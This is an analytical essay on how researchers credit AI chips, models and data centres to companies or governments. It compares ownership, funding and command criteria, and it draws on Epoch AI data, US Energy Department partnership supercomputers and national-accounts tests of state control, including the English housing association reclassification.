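# Classifying government stakes, funding and legal powers when comparing the AI capability of firms and states

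## Why government stakes and powers complicate the firm-versus-state comparison

Researchers who study the politics of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare the advanced AI capability of companies and governments. Capability here means, roughly, large AI models, the specialised chips that train and run them, and the data centres that house the chips. Most of these comparisons find that companies hold the larger share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by the AI hardware research group Epoch AI, reports that the private sector held 80% of the computing power in its dataset in 2025. According to the law professor Simon Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, industry had by 2022 released all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked by Stanford University's AI Index. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, shows a similar gap in funding.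 It compares about $3.3 billion of US federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024, though this leaves out Pentagon spending.

All of these figures depend on a rule for sorting cases. Epoch AI, for instance, lists an owner for each machine and assigns the machine to a sector, with a further category for public-private partnerships. The rule works well for a government laboratory or a data centre whose owner has few dealings with the state, but less well when a government holds a tenth of a company's shares, as the United States does at the chipmaker Intel, pays for much of what a company builds, or could take charge of it in a war. *Attribution* means crediting AI capability to a firm, a state or both. A *hybrid case* is a company or facility in which private parties and a government both hold rights, money or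 powers.

### Five kinds of government involvement

- Shareholdings are the most visible kind. A government buys shares in a company or receives them in return for support, as India may do with the model developer Sarvam AI, according to reports that Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, discusses.
- A golden share is a small or nominal share that carries special rights, such as a veto or a board appointment. China holds small stakes with such rights in some of its internet companies.
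- State investment funds put public money into companies on a government's behalf, often through a chain of subsidiaries. The Gulf states are building much of their AI this way. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) groups such funds with state-owned enterprises under the label "State-Corporate Fusion".
- Defence contracts make the government a customer. It receives a service, and perhaps some influence over the product, but no shares.
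- Requisition powers let a state take over the use or output of private property by legal order. They can apply to a company that has never sold the government anything.

Kalash, a fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, argues that nationalisation usually begins with measures short of seizure, such as equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government purchases and export controls. By this definition, Kalash argues, the nationalisation of AI is already under way. The definition is loose because it groups measures that give a government different things. An equity stake gives it a claim on profits, while an export control lets it forbid a sale, and a government can easily have one without the other.

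### Shares, votes and boards

A company is a legal person that owns its own chips and models. Its shareholders own shares in the company, so a government with 10% of the shares does not own 10% of the chips, and its shares give it no right to take any. An ordinary share gives its holder a vote and a claim on part of any profit the company pays out. Shareholders vote mainly to elect the board of directors and to approve a few large transactions, such as mergers. The board appoints the chief executive and sets the company's course, and the executives make day-to-day decisions about what to build and whom to serve. Even a large shareholder therefore influences a decision such as switching a model on or off indirectly, through the board and then the executives.

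Companies can also issue shares with unequal votes. Suppose a company has 100 million shares. The founders hold 20 million with ten votes each, and the other 80 million, including 10 million held by a government, carry one vote each. The founders then have 200 million of the 280 million votes. They are entitled to 20% of the profits but cast 71% of the votes, while the government is entitled to 10% of the profits but casts 3.6% of the votes, too few to elect a director against the founders' wishes.

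A warrant, which gives its holder the right to buy new shares at a fixed price before a set date, also separates money from votes. Suppose the government in the example also holds a warrant for 5 million ordinary shares at $20. If the market price rises to $50, the government can pay $100 million for shares worth $250 million. Its stake then grows to 15 million shares out of 105 million, or 14.3%. Until it uses the warrant, it gets no votes or dividends from those shares, and if the price stays below $20, it will probably never use it.

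A golden share can give its holder a veto despite a tiny stake. One share out of 100 million is worth next to nothing as an investment, but if the company's charter requires that shareholder's consent before the company sells a data centre, the holder can block a sale that every other shareholder wants.

Governments and companies can choose how far to separate the right to profits from the right to control. Kalash recommends that any public holding in an AI company sit in a ring-fenced fund, with capped or suspended votes and either no board seats or seats for independent trustees. That would be a *passive stake*, meaning shares without board seats, special information rights or unrestricted voting rights. Public stakes in AI companies had some political support in 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that President Trump spoke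 warmly in June of making the public partners in the AI companies. A month later, Moon (2026) relayed a Financial Times report in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea of giving US sovereign funds a 5% stake in each leading AI company. If such stakes were passive, the government would gain 5% of the profits without any say over the models.

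A state that owns part of an AI company might lose some influence over it. Kalash warns that the state may become less willing to investigate the company or enforce competition law against it, and suggests that companies could regard a small public stake as political insurance. A government shareholding is therefore poor evidence of government control unless one also knows its terms.

### Three criteria for attribution

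Capability could be credited to a state by one of three rules. The *ownership criterion* credits it to whoever holds the shares or the asset, the *funding criterion* to whoever pays for it, and the *command criterion* to whoever could give binding orders about it in a crisis.

How much of a firm's AI capability counts as the state's can vary widely depending on whether the comparison uses ownership, funding or legal powers. For example, a hypothetical company called Tarn runs 100,000 AI chips, all in one country. Private investors hold 90% of its shares, and the government holds the other 10% without voting rights. The defence ministry pays 60% of the cost of the chips under a long contract. An emergency statute allows the government to put its own work first on every chip in the country.

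The number of Tarn's 100,000 chips that count towards the state depends on the rule used. It is 10,000 by ownership, 60,000 by funding and all 100,000 by command. An analyst who assigns each company whole to whichever side has the larger part would credit the state with none of the chips by ownership and all of them by funding or command.

Classifying AI capability by who owns a firm overlooks the control a state can have through statutes and contracts. A funding criterion treats a customer as something like an owner, although a ministry that stops paying may be left with nothing. A criterion based on the state's power to command firms can be too broad. Most states can give companies some kind of order in an emergency, and if any such power were enough, almost no capability would count as private in any country and we would learn very little from the comparison. To be useful, this criterion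 has to take into account which orders the law permits and whether a company could carry them out in practice.

The comparison also has to separate two powers that people often confuse. The *power to direct* is the ability to make a company do something, such as supply a model or give priority to an order. The *power to deny* is the ability to make it stop doing something, such as serving certain users. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US government used the power to deny in June 2026. The Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. International access to the more widely used of the two returned on 1 July. The government issued the order under export-control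 law and did not need to own shares in Anthropic. The order gave the government no new use of the models, so it is good evidence of a power to deny but little evidence about whether the government has a power to direct.

### Firms or states as the main actors

The choice of criterion bears on a larger dispute among scholars of international politics over whether technology companies have become powers in their own right. The hardware data can support either view. Companies own most of the computers, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) places about 75% of the performance in the same dataset in the United States and 15% in China, which looks like a contest between two states. Readers who focus on ownership will want to know what a few chief executives intend and will doubt that a treaty among governments could settle much, while those who focus on location will treat the companies as national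 assets.

Ian Bremmer, who heads the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, is the best-known advocate of the view that firms are powers. In 2021 he proposed that the world was becoming "technopolar", meaning that a handful of technology companies now shape world politics alongside states. Bremmer's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* retells his main example, which is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Starlink kept Ukraine online after the Russian invasion of 2022. When Ukraine later asked for coverage in Crimea to support a drone attack on Russian naval vessels, Musk refused, and the Pentagon could not change his mind.

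Segal makes the case for AI in particular, pointing out that the leading laboratories understand their systems better than regulators do and could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax or content rules. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) draws on an older argument by the political economist Susan Strange, who held that markets had become the masters of governments on many crucial issues. Chesterman compares today's companies with the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of global trade and had its own army. He grants that today's companies have less economic and military power, but thinks their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. The comparison can also support the opposite view, since the British Crown took over the Company's territories and army in 1858.

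Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, thinks the technopolar idea is badly wrong. In *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing* (2022), he points to the Chinese government's move to prevent the sale of TikTok to an American buyer, and to US chip controls that went ahead although they hurt Apple and Intel. He accepts that large firms have some independent effect, but objects to treating them as equivalent to states because they depend on states for markets, permissions and sometimes capital. Stephen Walt of Harvard makes a more basic version of the argument, excerpted in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021). He argues that governments grant companies their legal privileges and control the legitimate use of force, and that people turn to governments in emergencies. CSIS's *Can Chipmunks Defeat Tigers?* also casts doubt on the idea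 that the wealth of technology companies turns into political or military power.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments have brought every dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses) that seriously altered state power under their authority in national security applications. The limit to national security applications is important. Nuclear weapons fit the claim completely. With the internet, the US government built separate classified networks for itself and left most of the commercial network in private hands, which is a much weaker kind of control.

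The two sides mostly cite different kinds of event. In most of the examples on the states' side, a government blocks a sale, an export or a group of users. These examples show that governments can block companies' activities, but few show a government making an unwilling company build or supply something. In the Starlink case, Bremmer describes a failed attempt at persuasion, which does not show what Musk would have done under a binding order.

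Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 comes closer to a test. The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* recounts that the company wanted a veto over two uses of its models, fully autonomous lethal strikes and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, Segal writes, while the company's Claude model was supporting US military operations in Iran. So a supplier could resist its own country's defence ministry, and the ministry could penalise it for doing so, though that is still some way short of commanding the model.

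The fairest description is probably the one in Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), that firms and states hold different kinds of power. States can regulate markets, restrict chips and impose costs. Companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Chesterman adds that state power depends on who is in office: the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of some advanced models in January 2025, and the next administration declined to enforce the rule. On this account, ownership is the best guide to routine decisions and the power to command is the best guide to exceptional ones, so an analyst has to say which kind of decision a claim is about.

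The balance between firms and the state also differs between countries. Bremmer now describes a technopolar United States, where company leaders have gained influence over the government itself, and a China where firms serve the Communist Party's goals. Segal likewise sees little question that the Party is in command in China, although its interests and those of the companies do not always overlap. Both may be right, but a table of chip counts uses a different criterion for each country if it credits American data centres to the companies that own them and Chinese data centres to the Party that could command them. Such a table would show a sharp contrast between the two countries even if their governments had identical legal powers.

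## Deciding what to count: chips, models or whole companies

Before applying any of the three criteria, an analyst has to decide what to count and why. "The state holds 10% of the country's AI capability" could refer to chips, models, researchers or companies. It could also mean that the state earns 10% of the profits, or that it can switch off 10% of the machines. Evidence for one of these claims is often useless for another.

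### Four units

Chip clusters are the easiest unit to count. A cluster is a large group of AI chips on one site that work together as a single computer. Outsiders can often estimate its size from company announcements or power-supply plans. Because chips differ in speed, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's widely used H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which estimates who holds the world's AI chips, counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, since each can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100.

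A model's weights are a file that costs very little to copy. If a laboratory gives a defence ministry a copy to run on the ministry's own servers, both have the whole model. Shares of a model can therefore add up to more than 100%.

Research staff matter most for claims about future capability, since they will build the next model. Nobody owns them, so a state that takes over a laboratory's computers may still lose the researchers.

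Comparing whole companies gives the simplest table but the least detailed one. Google's chips serve its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, as well as its search and advertising products and outside cloud customers. Crediting all of them to Google's models would overstate the computing power behind those models. Counting chips by owner would also greatly understate the computing power available to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, because in early 2026 they owned very few of the chips they used.

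Even the size of a single cluster depends on the measure. The largest public machine in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It had 22% of the performance of the largest private one, the Colossus cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI. El Capitan cost about $600 million and Colossus an estimated $7 billion, so by cost the public machine was 9% as large. Part of the difference may come from discounts, since US national laboratories have historically paid much less per chip than companies. If so, a comparison by spending would understate the government's computing power.

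### Four claims

When people say that a government "has" AI capability, they may mean any of four things.

- The government profits from it. A shareholder's profit depends on the company's whole business, so the company is the natural unit and the shareholding is the evidence.
- The government can use it, by running its own programs on the chips or putting its own questions to the model. The evidence is a contract or some other right of access.
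- The government can direct it, even against the wishes of the owner or operator.
- The government can stop it. An owner can shut down a cluster, but so can whoever controls the building or the electricity. A government can also do it by law, as with the licensing order to Anthropic.

A power to stop something cannot be divided into shares the way profits and hours of chip time can. If the owner of 50,000 chips, the landlord and the government can each shut the chips down, each has that power over all 50,000, so their shares would add up to 300%.

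### Owner, operator, host and user

Which of these claims holds for a cluster depends on who fills four roles. The *owner* has legal title to the chips, the *operator* runs the machines from day to day, the *host* provides the site and building, and the *user* runs programs on the chips. One company can fill all four roles, as xAI nearly did before SpaceX acquired it, but more often several companies share them.

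One example is a campus in Abilene, Texas, that is part of OpenAI's Stargate project. Epoch AI records a 2025 plan under which Oracle would lease the cluster and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. Epoch AI's table lists owners and users in separate columns, with Oracle as the owner and Microsoft and OpenAI among the users.

The second phase of the campus was to have about 300,000 chips. All three companies could truthfully count those chips as part of their computing power, so an analyst who added up the three counts would get 900,000. This triple counting also understates the state's share. If a government owned 100,000 chips of the same kind, and the country had only those and the 300,000 in Abilene, the government's share would be 25%. Counting the Abilene chips three times would reduce it to 10%.

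Construction phases can cause the same error. The plan for Abilene's third phase includes the chips from the first two, so adding the entries for the second and third phases counts 300,000 chips twice. Epoch AI avoids this in its totals by dropping an entry once a newer one replaces it. The general remedy is to pick one role, usually the owner, and enter each chip once under it. The other roles can go in separate columns that are excluded from the total.

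### How Epoch AI sorts computing power

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* counted clusters by owner and found that the private share of AI computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The clusters came from automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in successive 12-day windows, and from existing lists, including the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that relies on voluntary submissions. The researchers then checked the entries by hand. A system qualified if it had AI chips, stood on a single campus and, when it started up, reached at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer.

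The search found about 500 qualifying machines for 2019 to 2025, and 825 entries in all, including older and rejected systems. The researchers used 470 of these for the sector shares, leaving out, among others, 113 machines that were still plans and 92 possible duplicates.

They estimate that the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about 43% of Meta's computing power, 20% of Microsoft's, 10% of Amazon's and none of Apple's. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the dataset probably covers public machines more fully, which would make the private share look too low. For example, if a sample had 80 units of private computing power and 20 of public, and captured (to use invented rates) 15% of what companies have and 50% of what governments and universities have, the true totals would be 533 and 40, and the private share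 would be 93% rather than 80%. The researchers also think their data may understate the shift to companies.

The sector coding has three categories. A machine is private if a company owns it and public if a government body or university owns it. The third category, "Public/Private", covers machines with owners from both sectors and private projects that got more than 25% of their funding from a government. In 2025, about 80% of the computing power was private and about 15% was public, which leaves roughly 5% for the mixed category.

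The best-known figure for the private share uses the ownership criterion with a funding exception. Tarn, the hypothetical company from the previous section, would fall into the mixed category because a defence ministry paid for 60% of its chips. If the ministry had paid for 20%, all 100,000 chips would count as private. Government money can move a company's machine out of the private category, but the rule has no equivalent exception for a government machine that companies largely paid for.

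The mixed category made up only 5% of the total in 2025, so it hardly affected the result, but it may matter much more later. Epoch AI also classed as mixed some sites that were still only planned in 2025, including the second phase of Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi (about 2.5 million H100-equivalents), a project of the Saudi company Humain (1.5 million) and a campus in France (1.3 million). These figures are rough guesses, based mostly on planned power supply, and some of the sites may never reach that size. By comparison, all the working American machines in the dataset totalled 850,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025. If even a fraction of the planned projects go ahead, the split between private and public will depend heavily on how the analyst treats mixed cases.

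For its newer estimates, in *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI instead works out roughly how many chips the main manufacturers have sold and then assigns them to buyers, using company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The 71% covers only five companies, not the whole private sector, so it does not update the 80%. But all five are private-sector companies, so by ownership, the private sector held at least 71% of the computing power in these estimates.

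The estimates track ownership, not use. When a laboratory rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI credits them to the cloud company, which prevents the Abilene error. Any capacity a government rents likewise appears under the owner's name. The figures therefore cannot show how much AI a government can use. The same is true of the 2025 dataset, which notes that public bodies can rent time on private machines.

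Epoch AI also assigns ownership without strict legal or financial tests. Outside investors partly own some of xAI's data centres and will partly own Meta's planned Hyperion data centre, but Epoch AI counts the chips as belonging to xAI and Meta. If one of those investors were a state investment fund, the private total would include the state's share.

### The Energy Department's partnership machines

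In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced four AI supercomputers that it would build with industry partners. Two of them, Solstice and Equinox, are for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Solstice will have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Equinox 10,000, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025). The other two, Lux and Discovery, use AMD chips and are for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.

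The department is the host in all four cases, because the machines stand in its own laboratories. The other roles are harder to identify. In Reuters' *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025), a department official said that the department would host the two Oak Ridge computers, the companies would provide the machines and the capital, and both sides would share the computing power.

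That description probably fits Lux better than Discovery. In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025), Energy Secretary Chris Wright called Lux the first example of a new approach to partnerships, but announced Discovery as part of a competitive procurement, an ordinary way for a government to buy a computer. Argonne's machines differ in a similar way. The department described its whole arrangement with Nvidia and Oracle as shared investment and shared computing power, while Nvidia linked the new model, with its "industry investments and use cases", specifically to Solstice.

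| Machine | Host | Who pays | Who uses it | Legal owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | Mainly the companies, with some investment by the department | The department and the companies | Not announced |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | Probably the department, as buyer | Scientists, through the laboratory | Probably the government |
| Solstice | Argonne | The department and the companies | The department and the companies | Not announced |
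| Equinox | Argonne | Probably both | The department's researchers, perhaps the companies too | Not announced |

An ownership criterion needs the information in the last column, but neither the department nor the laboratories gave it when they announced the machines. Companies that provide a machine and the capital for it may well keep the title, but they could also transfer it immediately or after some years. The entry should be "Unknown" until someone publishes the contracts.

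The number of Solstice's 100,000 chips credited to the government depends on whether an analyst counts by host, owner or user. Counting by host assigns all of them to the government. Counting by owner assigns it none if the companies hold the title. Counting by user assigns it 50,000 if the two sides split the computing time equally, which is only an assumption here. Under Epoch AI's rule, a company-owned Solstice would count as private if public money covered up to 25% of the cost, and as mixed above that.

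Roach's report on Lux's debut at number 14 in the Top500, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026), describes Lux and Discovery as part of a $1 billion deal with the department. Bloomberg's *AMD's AI Chips to Power Supercomputers at Energy Department Lab* (2025) describes that sum as combined public and private investment, so only an unknown fraction of it counts as state funding.

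It is not always obvious who operates a supercomputer. A contractor, UT-Battelle, manages Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the US Department of Energy, so classifying strictly by operator would make even the laboratory's older supercomputers non-government machines. Few analysts would accept that, because the contractor acts on the department's behalf. A cloud company that runs a machine for a government may be in a different position if it also serves other customers.

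One part of the Argonne agreement is easy to classify. Until the new machines are ready, Oracle provides computing power to the department's scientists. The department is only a user in this arrangement, because it can run its work while the agreement lasts but would keep no chips if the agreement ended.

Lux has since gone into service. Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, reported in November that it was the first working machine of the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for AI in science. From that point, Lux belongs in a count of what the US government can use, at least for the department's share of the time. Whether it also belongs in a count of what the government owns is still doubtful.

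### In a country, or held by its government

Comparisons between countries raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three levels at which computing power can count as a country's own. It can belong to the country where the data centre stands (territory), the home country of the company that owns the data centre (provider), or the home country of the company that supplied the chips (chip vendor).

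They applied this to nine large cloud providers from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found 225 cloud regions (groups of connected data centres), of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, nine of which had only chips suited to running finished models, not to training new ones. Counting by the provider's home country shortens the list to the United States, China and a handful of European countries. By vendor, most of the chips came from Nvidia, an American company.

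Counting cloud regions can hide large differences in computing power. The European Union had 27 of the AI-equipped regions, the United States 26 and China 22, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives the United States about 17 times as much computing power as the European Union. Regions vary greatly in size, and the census leaves out clusters that are not part of a public cloud. It is therefore good evidence of where customers can rent AI chips, but not of how much computing power a country has. It also omits smaller local providers, so some countries may do better at the second level than it suggests.

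Each level supports a different claim. In the 2024 study that introduced the census method, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins reasoned that states with AI computing power on their territory are better placed to impose their rules on AI systems than states without it. Their claim concerns the power to direct and stop AI systems. The provider's home country may also have power over many of the same machines through the company. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, an analysis of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, estimates that US companies operate 48% of them when weighted by investment value. The chip vendor's country can restrict the supply of new chips but has less power over chips already running.

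None of the three levels measures what a government itself holds. An Amazon data centre in Frankfurt full of Nvidia chips is German by territory and American by provider and vendor, but neither government owns any of the chips. Readers can mistake national labels for government holdings, and Epoch AI warns that the "China" category in *AI Chip Owners* means companies based in China, not the Chinese government. Whether the Chinese state should get credit for those companies' chips depends on the [tests for state control](#) that come next.

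### A stake in a chipmaker

A chipmaker sells most of what it makes, and the buyers then own the chips. Counting the US government's tenth of Intel as a tenth of some part of America's AI would therefore be another error.

Suppose a government holds 10% of a chipmaker. The chipmaker sells 200,000 chips to a cloud company, which rents them to a laboratory, which trains a model on them. The government has a claim on 10% of what the chipmaker earned from the sale, but no claim on the chips or the model, so it would be wrong to count 20,000 chips and a tenth of the model as the government's. Percentages can be multiplied along a chain of shareholdings, for instance if the chipmaker owned part of the cloud company, but not across a sale.

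The Intel stake would add nothing to the government's total in Epoch AI's ownership data, which covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon but not Intel. The stake could still matter for a claim about future supply, such as whether the United States can make advanced chips at home. That claim requires counting factory capacity, which a table of clusters or models does not record.

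## Existing tests for whether a company belongs to the state

Government statisticians, trade lawyers and sanctions officials have long had to decide whether a company belongs to a state, and they have written rules for doing so. An AI analyst could borrow one of these rules to decide, for example, whether a Chinese company's chips should count towards the Chinese state's AI capability. The choice of rule matters because the same company can be public under one and private under another.

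Most of the tests classify a whole company as either part of the state or not. Statisticians, for example, put every company entirely into one sector. All of a company's chips therefore count as public if a government controls it through 51% of the votes, and none do if the government has 49% and no other means of control.

### Eight indicators of government control

The *System of National Accounts* is the international rulebook for national accounts, the statistics that record a country's output, income and debts. The 2008 edition, published by the United Nations and its partner organisations, classifies a company as a public corporation if government bodies control it, meaning that they can determine its general policy, including its main financial and operating policies. The government need not run the company from day to day or make its technical judgements. A company that certifies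 aircraft can be under government control even if its engineers decide freely which aircraft pass.

The rulebook lists eight indicators of control.

- Voting majority: Statisticians add together the votes of all public bodies, including votes held through other companies. If a ministry has 20%, a state bank 18% and a state-owned telephone company 15%, the government side has 53% and therefore control.
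- The board: A right to appoint or remove most of the directors will probably amount to control, whether it comes from a law or a contract. A veto over appointments can count too if it affects who gets the job.
- Key personnel: If the board is weak, the power to choose the chief executive, chairperson or finance director may decide the matter.
- Key committees: A government may have control if its people hold the majority on the board committees that set financial and operating policy.
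- Golden shares and options: A golden share does not prove control by itself. It does so only if it lets the government determine general policy in particular circumstances, and only once those circumstances exist. The same reasoning applies to an option to buy more shares.
- Regulation: Rules for a whole industry do not normally amount to control, even when they set prices. They may do so if they are so tight that they effectively dictate how the company does its business.
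- A dominant customer: If a company sells everything to public bodies, they may well control it. Even a minority of private customers usually means that the company makes its own decisions.
- Government lending: Control is more likely if the government attaches stricter conditions to a loan than a bank would, or if nobody else was willing to lend.

To illustrate the option rule, suppose a government holds 30 million of a company's 100 million shares and may buy 50 million new ones if the company tries to sell its data centres abroad. Using the option would give the government 80 million of 150 million shares, or 53%. The company stays private until it tries to make such a sale. After that, the statisticians have reason to treat it as public, because the government could take control whenever it wished.

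There is no formula for combining the indicators. One can be enough, or several weak ones may add up. The rulebook leaves the decision to statisticians' judgement, provided they treat similar cases alike. The IMF (2026) noted in a consultation paper that the boundary of the public sector is still hard to draw in practice because countries organise their state-owned enterprises differently.

The customer and regulation indicators would classify most of today's leading AI developers as private. A laboratory with a large defence contract and millions of paying private users does not depend on one customer. Statisticians also treat a company as independent if it can decide whether to deal with public bodies. Anthropic showed this independence when it resisted the Pentagon over two uses of its models.

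Two exclusions matter even more for the command criterion. Laws that apply to all companies, or to a whole industry, do not count as control over any one of them. Statisticians also disregard powers that arise only in wars, civil disorder or natural disasters. A requisition law that covers every data centre in the country is excluded on both grounds. These exclusions make sense for measuring an economy year by year, but they mean that nobody can infer from a company's national accounts label what a government could order it to do in a crisis.

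The United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* keeps the basic framework of the 2008 edition. A working draft of its chapter on control leaves the eight indicators of government control almost unchanged but tightens the rule for other investors. Under the draft, a private or foreign investor controls a company only if it has more than 50% of the voting power, either directly or through a chain of companies with control at every link. Under the 2008 text, a foreign investor with less than half the equity could also have control if, for example, it controlled the board.

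Under the draft, the same rights can therefore lead to different results depending on who holds them. Suppose an investor has 30% of the votes in an American AI company and the right to appoint five of its nine directors. The company is probably public if the investor is the US government, but it is not under foreign control if the investor is a Gulf state's investment fund, because national accounts treat a foreign government as a foreign investor. To compare several governments' influence over one company, an analyst would have to apply the same standard to all of them.

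### How English housing associations became public and then private again

Statisticians can use these indicators to move an organisation into the public sector without any change of ownership, as they did with English housing associations. These are mostly non-profit bodies that let homes at below-market rents. They own their homes and borrow from banks and bond investors. On 30 October 2015 the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) reclassified the roughly 1,500 associations registered in England from the private to the public sector.

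The decision rested on legal powers. The ONS's *Classification announcement* (2015) lists five that the government held through a regulator, the Homes and Communities Agency, under a 2008 act:

1. It could refuse consent when an association wanted to sell social housing, or set conditions on the sale.
2. It could direct how the association used the proceeds.
3. Its power of consent over sales continued even after an association left the official register.
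4. It could refuse to let an association wind itself up or restructure.
5. It had powers over management, including the power to appoint managers and officers.

Most of these powers let the government block an association's actions, and only those over sale proceeds and appointments let it make an association do something. The ONS nevertheless treated all five as signs of control, so statisticians do not always require a power to direct.

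The case is also hard to reconcile with the exclusion for industry-wide laws, because the 2008 act covered every registered provider. The ONS applied the European version of the rulebook, in which "special regulations" can be a sign of control. The act presumably differed from ordinary regulation in how deeply it let the state intervene. A safety rule sets out how all landlords must maintain their boilers, whereas these powers let an official decide whether an individual association could sell a particular block of flats. Rules for AI companies could raise the same difficulty. A duty to test models before release looks like ordinary regulation, but a regulator that could veto the sale of each data centre and install new managers would look much more like the housing regulator.

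Reclassifying housing associations into the public sector added £60 billion to public sector net debt in 2014–15 (3.3% of GDP) and £3.6 billion to that year's borrowing, according to *The reclassification of housing associations into the public sector*, a report by the OBR, the UK's budget watchdog. Clark (2015), the minister responsible for housing, told Parliament that the reclassification was "purely a statistical change".

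The ONS also backdated the change to July 2008, when the act took effect. After a further review in 2016, it concluded that the associations should have counted as public since July 1996. A historical series of AI capability could be revised in the same way. If an analyst decided in 2026 that an old statute gave a government control over its cloud companies, chips counted as private in earlier years would be reclassified as public.

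Ministers gave up powers over housing associations because they wanted the associations' debt off the public books. The government repealed the regulator's power of consent over sales, as the Department for Communities and Local Government's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Housing and Planning Act 2016 (Consequential Provisions) (England)* (2017) sets out. Local councils still had influence. Many had transferred their own housing to associations in exchange for board seats and votes as members, and some also had a golden share that let them block changes to an association's constitution.

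The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Regulation of Social Housing (Influence of Local Authorities)* (2017) describes how new regulations dealt with this. They removed the councils' votes as members, including golden shares, limited council nominees to 24% of a board, and stopped associations from requiring a majority of more than 75% for any decision. Nominees with 24% of a board cannot block a decision, because the other 76% can pass it without them. With 26%, they could block a decision that needed 75%, and the department thought this power might count as control.

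The arithmetic also applies to AI companies. Whether a government with a quarter of the votes can block decisions depends on the company's voting rules, which a list of shareholdings does not show.

The associations became private again on 16 November 2017. In *ONS reclassification of the housing association sector*, Ashby (2017) wrote to them on behalf of the regulator that the regulations had removed the last element of public control the ONS had identified. Organisations that councils had set up and wholly owned to manage council housing stayed public because the government exempted them.

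Little may really have changed. The OBR's *Housing associations classification changes and fiscal risks* observes that the government was unusually open about giving up only as much control as it needed to reverse the decision. The associations went on providing social housing, and the government would probably still have supported them in a financial crisis. The OBR calls the result a "fiscal illusion". A government could adjust its powers in the same way to make its AI industry look either private or part of the state.

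Courts did not follow the statisticians either. *Re-classifying housing associations* (Dave, 2017), a post on a housing-law blog, points to two rulings. In *Weaver*, the Court of Appeal treated a housing association as a public authority under human rights law while official statistics classed it as private. In *Macleod v Peabody*, after the ONS had moved associations into the public sector, a judge treated the act in dispute as private. The courts were deciding whether a particular function was public, and the association's statistical classification was at most a minor consideration.

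### Percentage rules

A simpler approach is to set a minimum state shareholding. This is easy to apply to hundreds of companies, but the minimum varies from 10% to just over half, and some rules also include control as a criterion.

The *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024) from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, advise governments on how to behave as owners. They cover any enterprise that the state owns or controls. Direct majority ownership is enough, but a minority stake counts only if other facts show control. Examples include the power to appoint most of the board or the chief executive, shareholder agreements and veto rights that give decisive influence. Whether a golden share is enough depends on the powers that come with it.

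Long-term use of a company's assets can also amount to control under the OECD guidelines, which is unusual among ownership rules. If a defence ministry had the right to use most of an AI company's chips for ten years, the OECD's definition might cover the company even though the ministry had no shares. An ordinary cloud contract would probably not qualify, since it covers a small part of the provider's machines.

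The OECD's definition excludes influence through genuine regulation, as well as stakes held through pension funds or asset managers to which the government has assigned the votes. It also normally excludes companies that a government holds for a limited and well-defined period after a bankruptcy. This exclusion might have covered the US government's majority stake in General Motors after the company's 2009 bankruptcy, though the government had not set an exit date. In national accounts, a voting majority would normally indicate government control for as long as it lasted.

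The OECD has changed its test over time. An earlier edition of its guidelines referred to "significant control, through full, majority, or significant minority ownership", which would have covered more minority stakes. Other bodies use different tests. Open Ownership's *Defining and capturing data on the ownership and control of state-owned enterprises* cites a standard for the oil, gas and mining industries under which a company is state-owned only if the government owns at least 50% plus one share. National definitions also differ so much that the OECD built a separate dataset, described in *Building a global dataset on state-owned enterprises*, that uses one definition for all countries.

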